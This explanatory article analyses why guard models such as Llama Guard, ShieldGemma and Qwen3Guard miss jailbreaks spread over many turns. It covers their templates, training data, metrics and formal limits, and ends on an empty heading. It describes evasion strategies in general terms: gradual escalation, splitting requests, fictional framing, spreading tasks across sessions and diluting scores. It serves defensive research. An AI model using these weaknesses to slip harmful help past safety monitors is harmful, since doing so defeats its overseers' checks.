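# Why safety classifiers such as Llama Guard miss jailbreaks spread over many turns

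## What a safety classifier does and what a multi-turn jailbreak is

A safety classifier labels text going into or out of a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Companies often run one alongside a chatbot as a second check, in addition to the chatbot's own training to refuse harmful requests. Some classifiers are language models, and Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is an early example. Safety classifiers catch openly harmful requests far more reliably than requests set inside a story or requests whose purpose emerges only over a whole conversation. In a multi-turn jailbreak, someone exploits this last weakness by seeking forbidden help through a series of messages, none of which has to state the aim.

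### Where the classifier sits

The target model is the chatbot that a classifier protects. An input classifier judges the user's message, usually before the target model answers it, and an output classifier judges the reply. Many services use both. For example, Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosting service for OpenAI's models, runs both the prompt and the reply through a set of classification models, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), add a third option, a detector inside the target model that reads internal signals while the model is working.

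An input classifier can stop a request before any harmful text exists, but it has to predict what the reply would contain. An output classifier checks the reply itself, but by then someone may already have seen, logged or copied the text. For this reason, Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, prefer to check before the model produces its first word. A service can also hold back the finished reply until the check is done, but this makes the user wait.

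Services respond to a flag in different ways. In the basic arrangement that Wang and colleagues describe, the service discards the reply and shows a stock refusal. Microsoft's Azure returns either an error or a reply marked as ended by the content filter. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a normal response that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping and labels the policy area. The developer can then send the same request to another Claude model. Sometimes the switch is automatic. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a narrow set of higher-risk requests goes to a less capable model or gets no answer. A classifier may also cut off a reply partway through. Anthropic then advises developers to reset the conversation, which discards whatever the earlier turns had built up.

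The target model can also refuse, and it does so in ordinary text. A jailbreak therefore has to get past both the model and the classifier, and a success rate measured on a chatbot without a classifier shows only how often it gets past the model.

### From word lists to guard models

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words or phrases. People still use such lists because they are cheap and fast. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, studies them in proxies, programs that sit between an application and a language model and inspect each request. Calling a second language model from the proxy would add 100 to 500 milliseconds per request, plus the cost of running it. But Corll concedes that rewording gets around a phrase list.

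Small trained classifiers came next. They learn from labelled examples instead of matching a list, and return a score for each category of harm. The Perspective API scores online comments for toxicity, insults and threats, and OpenAI's early moderation tool worked similarly. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) criticised the use of these tools on chatbots because none of them treated judging a user's request and judging a chatbot's answer as different tasks, each came with a fixed policy, and the underlying models were small.

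Inan and colleagues instead fine-tuned a language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, to do the job. Systems built this way are now called guard models. Llama Guard receives a written list of harm categories and the text to judge, then generates the word "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", it also lists the categories violated. The probability it assigns to that first word is its score. On Meta's own test set of user prompts, Llama Guard reached 0.945 and OpenAI's tool 0.764, on a measure where 1 is perfect. That test favored Llama Guard because it used the policy Llama Guard had trained on. On OpenAI's test set the two scored about the same, at 0.847 and 0.856.

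Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard's training data from conversations in which people had tried to draw harmful answers from a chatbot. They kept only the first message of each, generated new replies with a Llama model, and had in-house specialists label the resulting 13,997 prompts and responses. Llama Guard can take a long conversation as input, but its fine-tuning examples came from opening messages. It might well do worse when a harmful aim emerges only at the sixth message, although the general reading ability it gained from earlier training could help. Later versions have different base models and data, so we can't infer their performance from how the 2023 model was trained.

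Inan and colleagues write that Llama Guard "functions as a language model", and Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* describes a later version that also generates its verdict as text. This design doesn't tie the verdict to particular words, as a word list would. A trained model can still learn a lexical shortcut, a habit of reacting to particular words instead of the meaning of the text, if alarming words and harmful requests often appeared together in its training examples. Researchers can test whether a given guard model has done so by changing the words while keeping the meaning and checking whether the verdict changes.

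### The shape of a multi-turn jailbreak

A turn is one user message and the reply to it. A single-turn jailbreak makes the whole attempt in one message, though the attempt may be heavily disguised. Sheta and Masoudi describe a multi-turn jailbreak as one in which the user spreads the objective across messages that look harmless, and the last question gets its unsafe meaning from the earlier conversation.

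The best-known form of multi-turn jailbreak is gradual escalation, in which the conversation opens innocently and moves by small steps toward the forbidden subject. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) lists reframing and changes of role as other ways to get there. A user can also split a request into parts that each look less harmful than the whole. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on conversations with language models, notes that the target model may behave acceptably at nearly every turn while the conversation as a whole provides what it should have withheld. Other users build a fictional or pretended setting in which the request seems to have a legitimate purpose. This can take many turns or a single message, so a classifier's difficulty with fiction needs to be tested separately from its difficulty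 with long conversations.

In all these cases, the text a classifier usually checks lacks the evidence it needs. According to *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the request and the reply in a single turn may each show too little on their own to establish a violation.

Harmless conversations also follow these patterns. People ask more pointed questions as they learn, break work into pieces, and write fiction. Corll found that a phrase-based detector's false alarms on real conversations included role-play and creative writing with authority figures. A classifier that flagged every escalating conversation would flag too many harmless ones to be useful.

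### One turn, one conversation, several conversations

*SoK*, a survey of multi-turn attacks (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three scopes a defender can observe: the current turn only, the full history of one conversation, or several linked conversations. Someone reading a whole conversation may easily see an aim that no single turn reveals, but may be unable to see one that is split across several conversations.

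The first two scopes correspond roughly to two ways of scoring. Turn-level scoring judges each turn by itself and flags the conversation if any turn is flagged. Conversation-level scoring gives one judgment that depends on all the turns so far. An exchange classifier falls between the two, judging a reply together with the conversation that led to it. Earlier turns may not affect the verdict even when they are in the input. A guard model can receive the full history but be instructed to assess only the latest message, and Li and colleagues complain in *SpecGuard* that guard models given the whole history still return verdicts that don't refer to how one turn relates to the next.

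Scoring more text at once creates its own problems. A harmful signal weakens when it is scored together with much harmless text, which is called dilution. The conversation may also be too long for the classifier. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) compares whole-conversation with turn-by-turn scoring, but the small models it tested could take in only 512 tokens (word fragments). Long conversations had to be cut short, so their scores covered only part of the text.

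*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) observes that deployed chatbots run over whole sessions, but much of their evaluation still tests one turn at a time.

Jailbreaks spread over several conversations are even harder to catch than those within one. *Magnet* (2026) compares three ways of giving the same task to nine models: in one message, in parts within one conversation, and in parts with a fresh agent for each. Among the failed attempts, refusals fell from the first method to the second and again to the third, while more of the failures came from agents that couldn't do the task. *Magnet* doesn't claim that splitting a task across conversations always works. When it does work, improving a classifier that reads one conversation at a time won't help, because the missing evidence is in another conversation. The operator would have to connect activity across a user's sessions.

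### Counting hits and false alarms

Most classifiers give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that the operator picks. At a given threshold, recall, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. The invented counts below show one classifier's results at two thresholds on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations.

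| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 60 of 100 | 20 of 1,000 | 60% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Low | 80 of 100 | 100 of 1,000 | 80% | 10% | 0.57 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. At the high threshold, precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and F1 is 0.67. Lowering the threshold catches twenty more harmful conversations but adds eighty false alarms, so F1 falls.

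F1 also depends on the mix of conversations in the test, so comparing it across studies can mislead. If the high threshold and the two rates stay the same but the number of harmless conversations rises from 1,000 to 10,000, false alarms rise from 20 to 200 and F1 drops to 0.33, although the classifier hasn't changed. On a real service, where harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones, a false-positive rate that looks small in a balanced test can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

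AUC is the chance that a random harmful conversation scores above a random harmless one, regardless of the threshold. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the harmful conversations tend to score lower than the harmless ones. A good AUC means that some threshold would separate the two groups well, but the operator may not have found it. Sheta and Masoudi give an extreme case. They used artificial harmless chats on topics such as cooking and travel to set the threshold for a detector that reads a model's internal signals. At that threshold, the detector flagged more than 90% of harmless conversations from real users.

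Scoring each turn separately makes false alarms more likely in longer conversations, because any turn can trigger one. Suppose each harmless turn has a 1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others. A harmless ten-turn conversation then has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, of being flagged at least once. An operator who wants few false alarms on long conversations has to raise the threshold for each turn, which makes the classifier more likely to miss faint signals.

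### The attack conversations used in tests

Four names recur in the tests of these classifiers.

- Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) is a set of 537 conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, that experienced human testers wrote for Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*.
- Crescendo is a method of gradual escalation that software can carry out, so research teams generate their own Crescendo conversations; Sheta and Masoudi used 149 successful ones.
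- SafeMTData contains 1,680 attack conversations that a language model generated, according to *Beyond Single-Turn*.
- *SafeDialBench* (2025) is a collection of dialogues in Chinese and English that covers several jailbreak strategies; the *SpecGuard* tests used 3,602 Chinese and 3,639 English ones.

These sets measure different things. MHJ keeps only attempts that succeeded against chatbots with no guard model in front of them, so its conversations weren't selected for getting past a classifier. It also leaves out the chatbots' replies, so it can't be used as it stands to test an output classifier. Li and colleagues explain in *SpecGuard* that SafeDialBench labels a conversation harmful when the chatbot's reply broke the rules, whereas SafeMTData labels a conversation harmful because it follows an attack plan, even if the chatbot refused at the end. If a classifier calls such a refusal safe,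 it is right about the reply, but the test still records a miss.

### Does spreading a request do more than add tries?

Someone who sends ten messages may succeed just because they get ten chances. If each attempt has the same independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 10%, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 65% of the time, even if the order of the messages makes no difference.

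According to Corll, Yang and colleagues argued in 2025 that multi-turn jailbreaks are roughly equivalent to repeated single-turn attempts, with similar success rates, and that their success follows the curve S(k) = A − B·e^(−ck). Here k is the number of attempts, A is the ceiling, B is how far below the ceiling the curve starts, and c is how fast it climbs. Independent retries produce this curve with A and B both equal to 1. But many other processes also rise quickly and then level off, so the fit alone is weak evidence that multi-turn jailbreaks work only through retrying.

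In a more direct comparison, Li and colleagues found in their 2026 survey that, for the two attack methods they tested, deliberately organised sequences succeeded more often than repeated attempts of comparable length. They describe this as consistent with organisation contributing to success, which seems suitably cautious for a test of two methods. Matching the number of attempts is important because attack methods usually come as complete packages, and *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one may beat another merely because it has a larger search budget. On this evidence, organisation probably adds something, and extra tries probably account for a good part of the success rates reported in studies without this control.

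Both sides of this dispute measure success against the target model. Even if retries and organised sequences succeeded equally often, they would differ for a classifier. A person who retries keeps restating the request, and each restatement is another chance to catch it. Corll's detector, for example, raises its score when consecutive messages share much of their wording. An organised sequence may never state the request. The same detector flagged 534 of 588 attack conversations that Corll had assembled largely from known suspicious phrases, and it falsely flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless ones. It caught nothing in SafeMTData, where the wording is deliberately innocuous, and Corll thinks no phrase list could catch those conversations. A guard model can in principle detect harmful meaning behind innocuous wording, provided its input includes the turns that carry that meaning and its verdict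 takes them into account.

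## What published templates and model cards tell guard models to judge

The maker of a guard model decides which text goes into the input and which part of that text the verdict covers. Most makers publish both decisions in a prompt template (the fixed text into which a developer's software inserts the conversation) and a model card (a short document on the model's training and intended use). These documents are good evidence of the model's design but weaker evidence of its behavior, because a model can learn something other than what its template specifies.

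### One call to Llama Guard

Each call to Llama Guard consists of one prompt, which Inan and colleagues divide into four parts: the guidelines, the type of classification, the conversation and the output format. The developer's software sets the role to "User" to check a user's message or "Agent" to check a reply. The same model does both checks, and only the wording of the prompt changes.

The guidelines are a list of hazard categories, each with a code, a name and sometimes a description. Developers can substitute their own list. Inan and colleagues wanted the verdict to depend on whatever list the prompt contains, so they varied the list during training. In some examples they dropped categories the text didn't violate. In others they dropped every category it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe".

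Next, the software inserts the conversation, labeling each message "User" or "Agent" and marking the conversation's start and end with lines of ordinary text. A closing instruction specifies which role to assess and how to format the answer, with the verdict on the first line and the codes of any violated categories on the second.

In the 2023 version, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so software can read the score from the first token's probabilities. If "unsafe" gets 0.3 and "safe" gets 0.7, the model outputs "safe". Software that reads only the word lets the text through, but a threshold of 0.2 on the probability of "unsafe" would flag it. A developer who wants a score for one category repeats the call with only that category on the list.

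Google's guard model works in nearly the same way, except that its answer begins with "Yes" or "No". *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives the formula for its score:

score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) ÷ (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the word. T controls how sharply the score separates the two answers, and a larger α moves the score closer to 0.5. Google used T = 1 and α = 0 in its tests, so the score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.3, "No" has 0.6 and all other words have 0.1 in total, the score is 0.33.

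### From "the above conversation" to "only the last"

In the template for the first Llama Guard, Meta asked for a safety assessment for the chosen role "in the above conversation". Meta narrowed this to "ONLY THE LAST" message from that role in the second version, documented in *Llama Guard 2*. It kept the narrower wording for version 3, documented in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, and for version 4. The opening line of all four templates refers to "messages in conversations", so in versions 2 to 4 only the closing instruction limits the assessment to the last message.

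Earlier turns can still inform the verdict. In Meta's worked example for versions 3 and 4, a user asks about the colors of two everyday things. The prompt includes both questions and both answers, but the instruction is to judge only the second answer. If the user's last message had been only a request to continue, the classifier would have had the earlier text needed to interpret it. When used this way to check a reply, Llama Guard is an exchange classifier, at least by design.

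Under the new wording, the verdict covers only the last reply, so the correct output is "safe" if an early reply broke the policy and the last one is harmless. If the harm comes from several replies combined, the output depends on how the classifier treats the last one. Meta's category descriptions cover content that "enables" a harm, and the last reply may enable something in context that it wouldn't enable in isolation. The template therefore allows the classifier to catch some of these conversations.

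This restriction is useful in a live service, which calls the classifier at every turn to decide whether to block the newest message. Under the first version's wording, a single unsafe message would justify an "unsafe" verdict on every later turn, however harmless, and the user would have to start again. With the narrower question, each verdict concerns a message the service can still block. But a conversation then passes if each turn passes, so the scoring is turn-level even when the classifier reads the full history.

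Meta also changed the policy text. Some categories in the first version gave extra weight to cases where a person indicated that they might act on the information, which a user might have done several messages earlier. From version 2 on, the descriptions concern content an AI model creates. A developer could restore the older kind of clause by supplying custom descriptions.

Meta also says that when the classifier checks a user's message, the prompt must not include the agent's response. This presumably means the response to that message, since an input classifier normally runs before there is one. But a developer could misread the rule and remove all the earlier replies too, and the classifier would then see only the user's half of the conversation. In Meta's worked examples, the classifier checks an agent's message, so they don't show whether to keep earlier replies when checking a user's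 message.

### Other guard models

Most other makers also have their guard models judge a single message or a single reply. The table combines the makers' documentation with base models and training-set sizes from *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that lists them for 18 guard models. B stands for a billion parameters, and K for a thousand tokens.

| Guard model | Size and base model | What it reads | What the verdict covers | Training data |
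|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 (2023) | 7B; Llama 2 | A conversation; 4K tokens in training | The user's or the agent's messages | 13,997 prompts and replies, from opening messages only |
| Llama Guard 2 (2024) | 8B; Llama 3 | A conversation | The last user or agent message | Anthropic's conversations and in-house data |
| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | 1B, 8B, 11B; Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | A conversation, with an image in the 11B version | The last user or agent message | Anthropic's conversations and in-house data |
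| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 12B; Llama 4 Scout | A conversation, with images | The last user or agent message | Llama Guard 3's data with additions |
| ShieldGemma (2024) | 2B, 9B, 27B; Gemma 2 | One prompt, or a prompt and its reply; 8K tokens in training | Whether the prompt or reply breaks one stated rule | 10,500 single prompts and prompt–reply pairs |
| WildGuard (2024) | 7B; Mistral 7B v0.3 | A prompt and its reply | Harm in the prompt, harm in the reply, and whether the reply is a refusal | 86,759 single prompts and prompt–reply pairs |
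| Granite Guardian (2024) | 2B, 8B; Granite 3.0 | A prompt, or a reply with its context | One named risk in the prompt or reply | Single prompts and prompt–reply pairs |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (2025) | 8B; Llama 3.1 | One or more turns, up to 8K tokens | One rating for the user, one for the agent | 514,617 samples |
| Qwen3Guard, generative (2025) | 0.6B, 4B, 8B; Qwen3 | A dialogue | The latest user message or the reply | 1.19 million prompts and replies |
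| Qwen3Guard, streaming (2025) | 0.6B, 4B, 8B; Qwen3 | The user's message, then the reply as it appears | The message, and each token of the reply | Replies with a label for every token |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | 21B, 117B; gpt-oss | A written policy and a text | Whether the text breaks the policy | OpenAI's in-house data |

ShieldGemma's template has slots for one user question and one chatbot reply, but none for earlier turns. To check several kinds of harm, a developer makes a separate call for each and takes the highest score. IBM's Granite Guardian (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) also judges one risk per call. WildGuard (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) returns its three verdicts together, which lets a service distinguish a harmful request that the chatbot refused from one that it answered.

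Nemotron Safety Guard comes closest to conversation-level scoring. Its model card, NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), allows several turns as input and specifies an assessment "for the above conversation", but the output has one rating for "the user message" and one for "the agent response". In a ten-turn conversation, the user rating could cover all ten user messages or only the last. The card's two examples don't resolve this because each has only one user message. NVIDIA's wording resembles that of the first Llama Guard, and a developer would have to test the model to find out how it treats an unsafe message from earlier in the conversation.

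The generative version of Qwen3Guard receives the dialogue and returns a verdict on the latest message or reply, according to the Alibaba team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). It has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as safe or unsafe. Its jailbreak category covers text that explicitly attempts to override the target model's instructions, which a multi-turn jailbreak doesn't need to contain. Llama Guard's hazard list has no jailbreak category. The Llama Guard 4 card that NVIDIA hosts refers developers to a separate classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, for detecting attacks on the prompt.

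The streaming version of Qwen3Guard judges a reply while the target model is still writing it. To train it, the Qwen team had to find the token at which an unsafe reply becomes unsafe. They cut each reply off at successive points and had several language models continue it. A point counted as a candidate if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. A second language model then judged the text up to that point and was told not to predict what would follow. The team applied the unsafe label only where both tests agreed. They added the second test because language models sometimes continue harmless beginnings in harmful ways. This is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but text that is clearly leading toward harm is still labeled "safe". Such text may make up most of a multi-turn jailbreak.

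gpt-oss-safeguard leaves the unit of judgment to the developer. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss safeguard 120b*, it classifies text against a policy that the developer writes. The policy could define a violation as something that a whole conversation does, and the text could be the transcript. OpenAI's *gpt oss safeguard technical report* recommends the models for exactly this kind of policy classification and advises against using them as the chatbot itself. Of the designs in the table, this one makes a conversation-level verdict easiest to request. How accurate such a verdict would be is a separate matter.

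### What the training examples contained

Google and IBM, like Meta, took multi-turn conversations published by Anthropic and discarded the later turns. Google used 14,000 of them, according to *ShieldGemma*. It cut half down to the first message and the other half to the first message and reply, then mixed them with 120,000 synthetic examples before selecting a smaller set for labeling. At IBM, Padhi and colleagues kept the opening prompts and paired them with new replies from three models, which gave 7,000 pairs for human labeling. These choices were deliberate, as single prompts and pairs match the question these models have to answer and are presumably much cheaper to label than conversations.

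Two data sets for training safety classifiers include disguised requests, but each disguise fits in one message. Rao and colleagues collected tactics from real chats and combined two to seven of them to rewrite plain requests, both harmful and harmless. Padhi and colleagues used 24 rewriting strategies. One of these splits a request into parts for the target model to reassemble, but all the parts are in the same prompt. Both teams also generated harmless prompts that sound alarming, so that the classifier would learn not to react to alarming words alone. This training covers the single-message form of several tricks that multi-turn jailbreaks use. Some of it might transfer to longer conversations, though neither data set includes examples of a purpose that emerges over several turns.

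There is less evidence about the other models. A count of 1.19 million prompts and replies doesn't show how many include earlier turns. The same is true of NVIDIA's 514,617 samples and any data Meta has added since 2023.

A template alone doesn't show which messages a guard model has learned to judge. The first Llama Guard's instruction covered all of a role's messages, but its training conversations had only one message from each role. "The user's messages" and "only the last user message" therefore referred to the same text, so training didn't teach the model to distinguish them. If Meta had used the later "last user message" wording in 2023 with the same data, the classifier might have behaved almost identically. Earlier turns may also affect a model's answer even when the instruction covers only the last one. Researchers can measure this by changing the earlier turns while keeping the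 last one fixed.

### Releases of 2026

No different unit of judgment has become standard among newer guard models. Wu and colleagues include two recent models from Alibaba, YuFeng-XGuard (0.6B and 8B, with 2.8 million training samples) and Octopus (14B, with 200,000). Both judge prompts and replies and explain their verdicts. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that checks a reply sentence by sentence as it is generated. The classifier's template includes one user query and the reply so far, but no earlier turns, and tells it to judge "the CURRENT AGENT RESPONSE only".

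Some of this year's designs do train on conversations. *CompanionSafe* (2026) presents CompanionGuard, a guard model for chatbots that play a companion or character. Its training examples come from conversations in which the chatbot broke the rules. Each conversation up to and including the first turn with a rule-breaking reply is an unsafe example, and the same conversation without that turn is a safe one. Later turns are discarded. If the chatbot's first reply broke the rules, there is no safe example.

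This construction encourages the classifier to focus on the latest reply, since the two examples share everything before the final turn. It also labels every step of the build-up "safe". Those labels are correct for a classifier that has to judge the latest reply, but a model trained on them learns to pass the opening stages of conversations that later went wrong, which makes it unsuitable for early warning. The method also needs an identifiable offending reply, so a conversation in which no single reply breaks the rules has no t* and can't supply an unsafe example.

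*UniGuard* (2026) uses a broader target for part of its training data, which consists of conversations that a language model writes to order. The label for these applies to "assistant behavior across the multi-turn conversation". The instructions call for natural dialogue with some ambiguity, reframing or escalation, in which each turn contributes something and the user normally doesn't state a malicious aim. These conversations are much closer to multi-turn jailbreaks than a set of opening messages is, but they may escalate more neatly than the ones people produce.

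The guard models in *Defensive M2S* (2026) give one label to an entire conversation. To save computation, they read a compressed version that lists the user's messages and leaves out the chatbot's replies. A classifier can still detect a line of questioning developing across those messages and judge what the user seems to want, but it can't determine whether the chatbot provided it.

### What the calling software sends

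Even a model that accepts a full conversation receives only what the developer's software passes to it. Many developers call guard models through a wrapper, which is code that lets them use different models through the same function. Mozilla.ai, in *Llama Guard*, documents one for Llama Guard 3. It takes one string for the user's prompt and, optionally, another for the reply, with no separate field for earlier turns. The underlying template was designed for a conversation, but it receives at most one turn, so Llama Guard works as an output classifier with only one message of context.

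The wrapper also returns only the verdict and the categories, not a score, so the model's choice between two words determines the threshold. A developer who wanted to catch fainter signals, accepting more false alarms, would have to bypass the wrapper and read the probability directly.

A developer could supply the missing history by pasting the whole transcript into the prompt string. The template would then present the transcript as one long user message, so a guard model told to judge "only the last" user message would judge the whole conversation. However, the input would look unlike the short prompts that at least the first Llama Guard was trained on. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for gpt-oss-safeguard, described in *gpt oss safeguard*, accepts a single string, and Mozilla.ai instructs developers in the documentation to include any conversation context in that string. Developers who follow that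 advice keep the history, but it is missing by default.

Sample code also defaults to checking a single message. The example from a UC San Diego service that offers gpt-oss-safeguard passes the model a policy and one user message. The example in the Llama Guard 4 card on NVIDIA's site also passes one user message, and the card points to a separate blog post for conversations of several turns. A company with a safety team may well write its own code, but a small developer who copies the example gets a classifier that doesn't see earlier turns.

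Leaving out history reduces computation and helps keep the input within the classifier's length limit. Suppose each turn has 500 tokens. Over ten turns, a classifier that reads only the newest turn processes 5,000 tokens. One that rereads the entire conversation each time processes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or 27,500, unless the server stores and reuses its earlier work. The conversation would also exceed an 8K-token input limit during its seventeenth turn, even before counting the hazard list, and the developer would then have to decide which turns to drop.

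Researchers often call the models the same way the wrappers do. For the reply judgments in TRACE, Wu and colleagues gave each of the 18 guard models one prompt and one reply. These models included the Llama Guard versions whose templates allow a longer conversation, so their scores on this benchmark measure how they perform without any conversation history.

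## The formal argument: how acceptable turns can add up to a harmful conversation

A classifier that checks one turn at a time can label every turn correctly and still pass a conversation that breaks the operator's policy. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik formally define such conversations as "conversational risk accumulation" in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*.

### The condition

Write a conversation as S = (t₁, t₂, …, tₙ), where each turn tᵢ = (uᵢ, rᵢ) consists of the user's message uᵢ and the chatbot's reply rᵢ. Risk has accumulated in S if all three of these lines hold:

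- y(S) = 1
- maxᵢ g(tᵢ) < τ
- maxᵢ G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ

The label y(S) is 1 if the conversation as a whole violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The function g scores one turn from 0 to 1 without any history, and τ is its threshold. Under the second line, even the worst turn scores below τ. The function G also scores one turn but takes the earlier turns S₁…ᵢ₋₁ into account, and θ is its threshold. Under the third line, G's score reaches θ on at least one turn.

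Mishra and colleagues require only that some G of this kind exists. Taken literally, this excludes almost nothing, because G could be 1 for this one conversation and 0 for every other. The definition becomes useful if it also requires G to stay below θ on nearly all harmless conversations. Mishra and colleagues measure false alarms in their experiments but leave them out of the definition.

The second line depends on the classifier as much as on the conversation. A weak classifier can satisfy it by missing an openly harmful message, so a miss doesn't prove that the harm was spread over several turns. The first line depends on the policy. If the policy covers only single messages, as the instructions of most guard models do, a conversation made of acceptable messages has y(S) = 0 even if those messages are harmful in combination.

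G scores the newest turn given the earlier ones, as specified in the later Llama Guard templates. A classifier can therefore catch accumulated risk without judging the whole conversation, provided the history changes its score.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of harmful conversation by meaning instead of by score. A conversation contains direct harm if a single message realises a harmful intent by itself, so a classifier needs no context to detect it. Single-prompt guard models come from this setting. In the second kind, some subset of the user's messages jointly entails the harmful intent, although no single message does. This distinction is the same however good a classifier is, but it depends on the set of harmful intents, which the paper acknowledges nobody can specify in advance.

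### Adding up weak scores

Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives the five turns of a harmful conversation the invented scores in the second column below. The other columns combine the scores up to each turn in different ways.

| Turn | Score | Maximum so far | Mean so far | Running sum | Running sum after subtracting 0.10 per turn |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
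| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1.40 | 0.90 |

Turn-level scoring amounts to judging a conversation by its highest-scoring turn, which here scores 0.35, so the conversation passes. The mean is 0.28, and since a mean can never exceed the maximum, it can't flag a conversation that the maximum misses at the same threshold. Giving later turns more weight doesn't help. Corll considers weights that rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last, which give an average of 0.29 here. Corll also proves that if every turn has the same score, a weighted average equals that score however many turns there are. In five of nine handwritten attack sequences, Corll's phrase list matched every user turn, yet the weighted average stayed between 0.3 and 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7.

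Averaging also hides a single strong cue. If one turn scores 0.90 and nineteen harmless turns score 0.05 each, the mean is 1.85 ÷ 20, or about 0.09. This is dilution in its simplest form, and it gets worse with every harmless turn that someone adds. The maximum is still 0.90. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports the same problem within a single long text. Its detectors read a model's internal signals for each token, and a weighted average over the tokens dilutes the signal when only a small portion is harmful. One remedy in that paper is to use the highest-scoring token instead. Another is to average over short windows and take the highest window. Neither would catch the five-turn conversation, where the best three-turn window averages only 0.32. (A guard model that reads a whole transcript doesn't literally average turn scores, so whether it suffers from dilution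 is a question for experiments.)

The running sum passes 0.5 at the third turn. But a plain sum partly measures length, so almost any conversation that lasts long enough will also pass 0.5. A harmless chat that scores 0.05 at every turn passes it at the eleventh.

The usual repair is to subtract what a harmless turn would contribute. *SafeDream* (2026) does this with a method from industrial quality control called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum":

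Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

Λₜ is the risk score of turn t, converted to log-odds, and κ is the average Λₜ in harmless conversations. The sum starts at zero and can't fall below it, and the system raises an alarm when the sum reaches a set level. The last column of the table shows the same kind of sum for the raw scores, with κ = 0.10. This sum passes 0.5 at the fourth turn, but it stays at zero for the chat that scores 0.05 at every turn.

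*SafeDream* predicts that the sum will stay near zero in harmless conversations. This holds if their scores barely vary. If the scores fluctuate around κ, the sum tends to creep upward because it can rise freely but can't go below zero, so a long harmless chat may eventually set off the alarm. Setting κ somewhat above the harmless average makes these false alarms much rarer, but it also means missing the faintest build-ups. *SafeDream* also cites a proof that CUSUM gives the shortest delay for a given false-alarm rate. The proof assumes independent observations with known distributions before and after the change, and the turns of a conversation are hardly independent.

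Corll's alternative starts from the highest turn score and adds a persistence term of at most 0.45, proportional to the share of turns that score above zero. Four turns that each score 0.50 therefore get a combined score of 0.95, compared with 0.50 under a weighted average. Further bonuses apply when the matches span several categories, when scores keep rising, or when the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The persistence term suits a phrase list, which gives a score of exactly zero when nothing matches. A guard model gives nearly every text some small probability of being unsafe, so the term would add about 0.45 to every conversation.

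The gain is also sensitive to the weights. When Corll raised the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.400, recall on the validation data rose from 77.4% to 89.8%. Two of the phrase categories have a weight of 0.3, and 0.3 + 0.4 is exactly the threshold of 0.7, so a group of artificial attacks reached it at once. Scores from real conversations would presumably not fall so exactly on the threshold.

All these methods need harmful turns to score at least slightly higher than harmless ones. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit on what a classifier can do without such a difference. They study AI agents that each produce a fragment of one harmful product, but the proof covers any classifier that sees one piece at a time:

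recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV ≤ ε

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any set of observations' probability in harmful traffic and its probability in harmless traffic. If ε is 0.05 and the operator tolerates a false-positive rate of 1%, recall per fragment can't exceed 6%, however large the classifier or its training set.

Hu and Wang distinguish between a fragment being harmless and a fragment looking like ordinary traffic. A harmless fragment may still look unusual, in which case a classifier can catch it. Detection becomes impossible only when the fragments also look ordinary. The bound applies to a single fragment, and if turns are independent and ε is 0.01, the ceiling over twenty turns is up to 0.20, so tiny differences can become useful when a system accumulates them. A classifier that reads the turns together can also use the relations between them.

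### The price of a lower threshold

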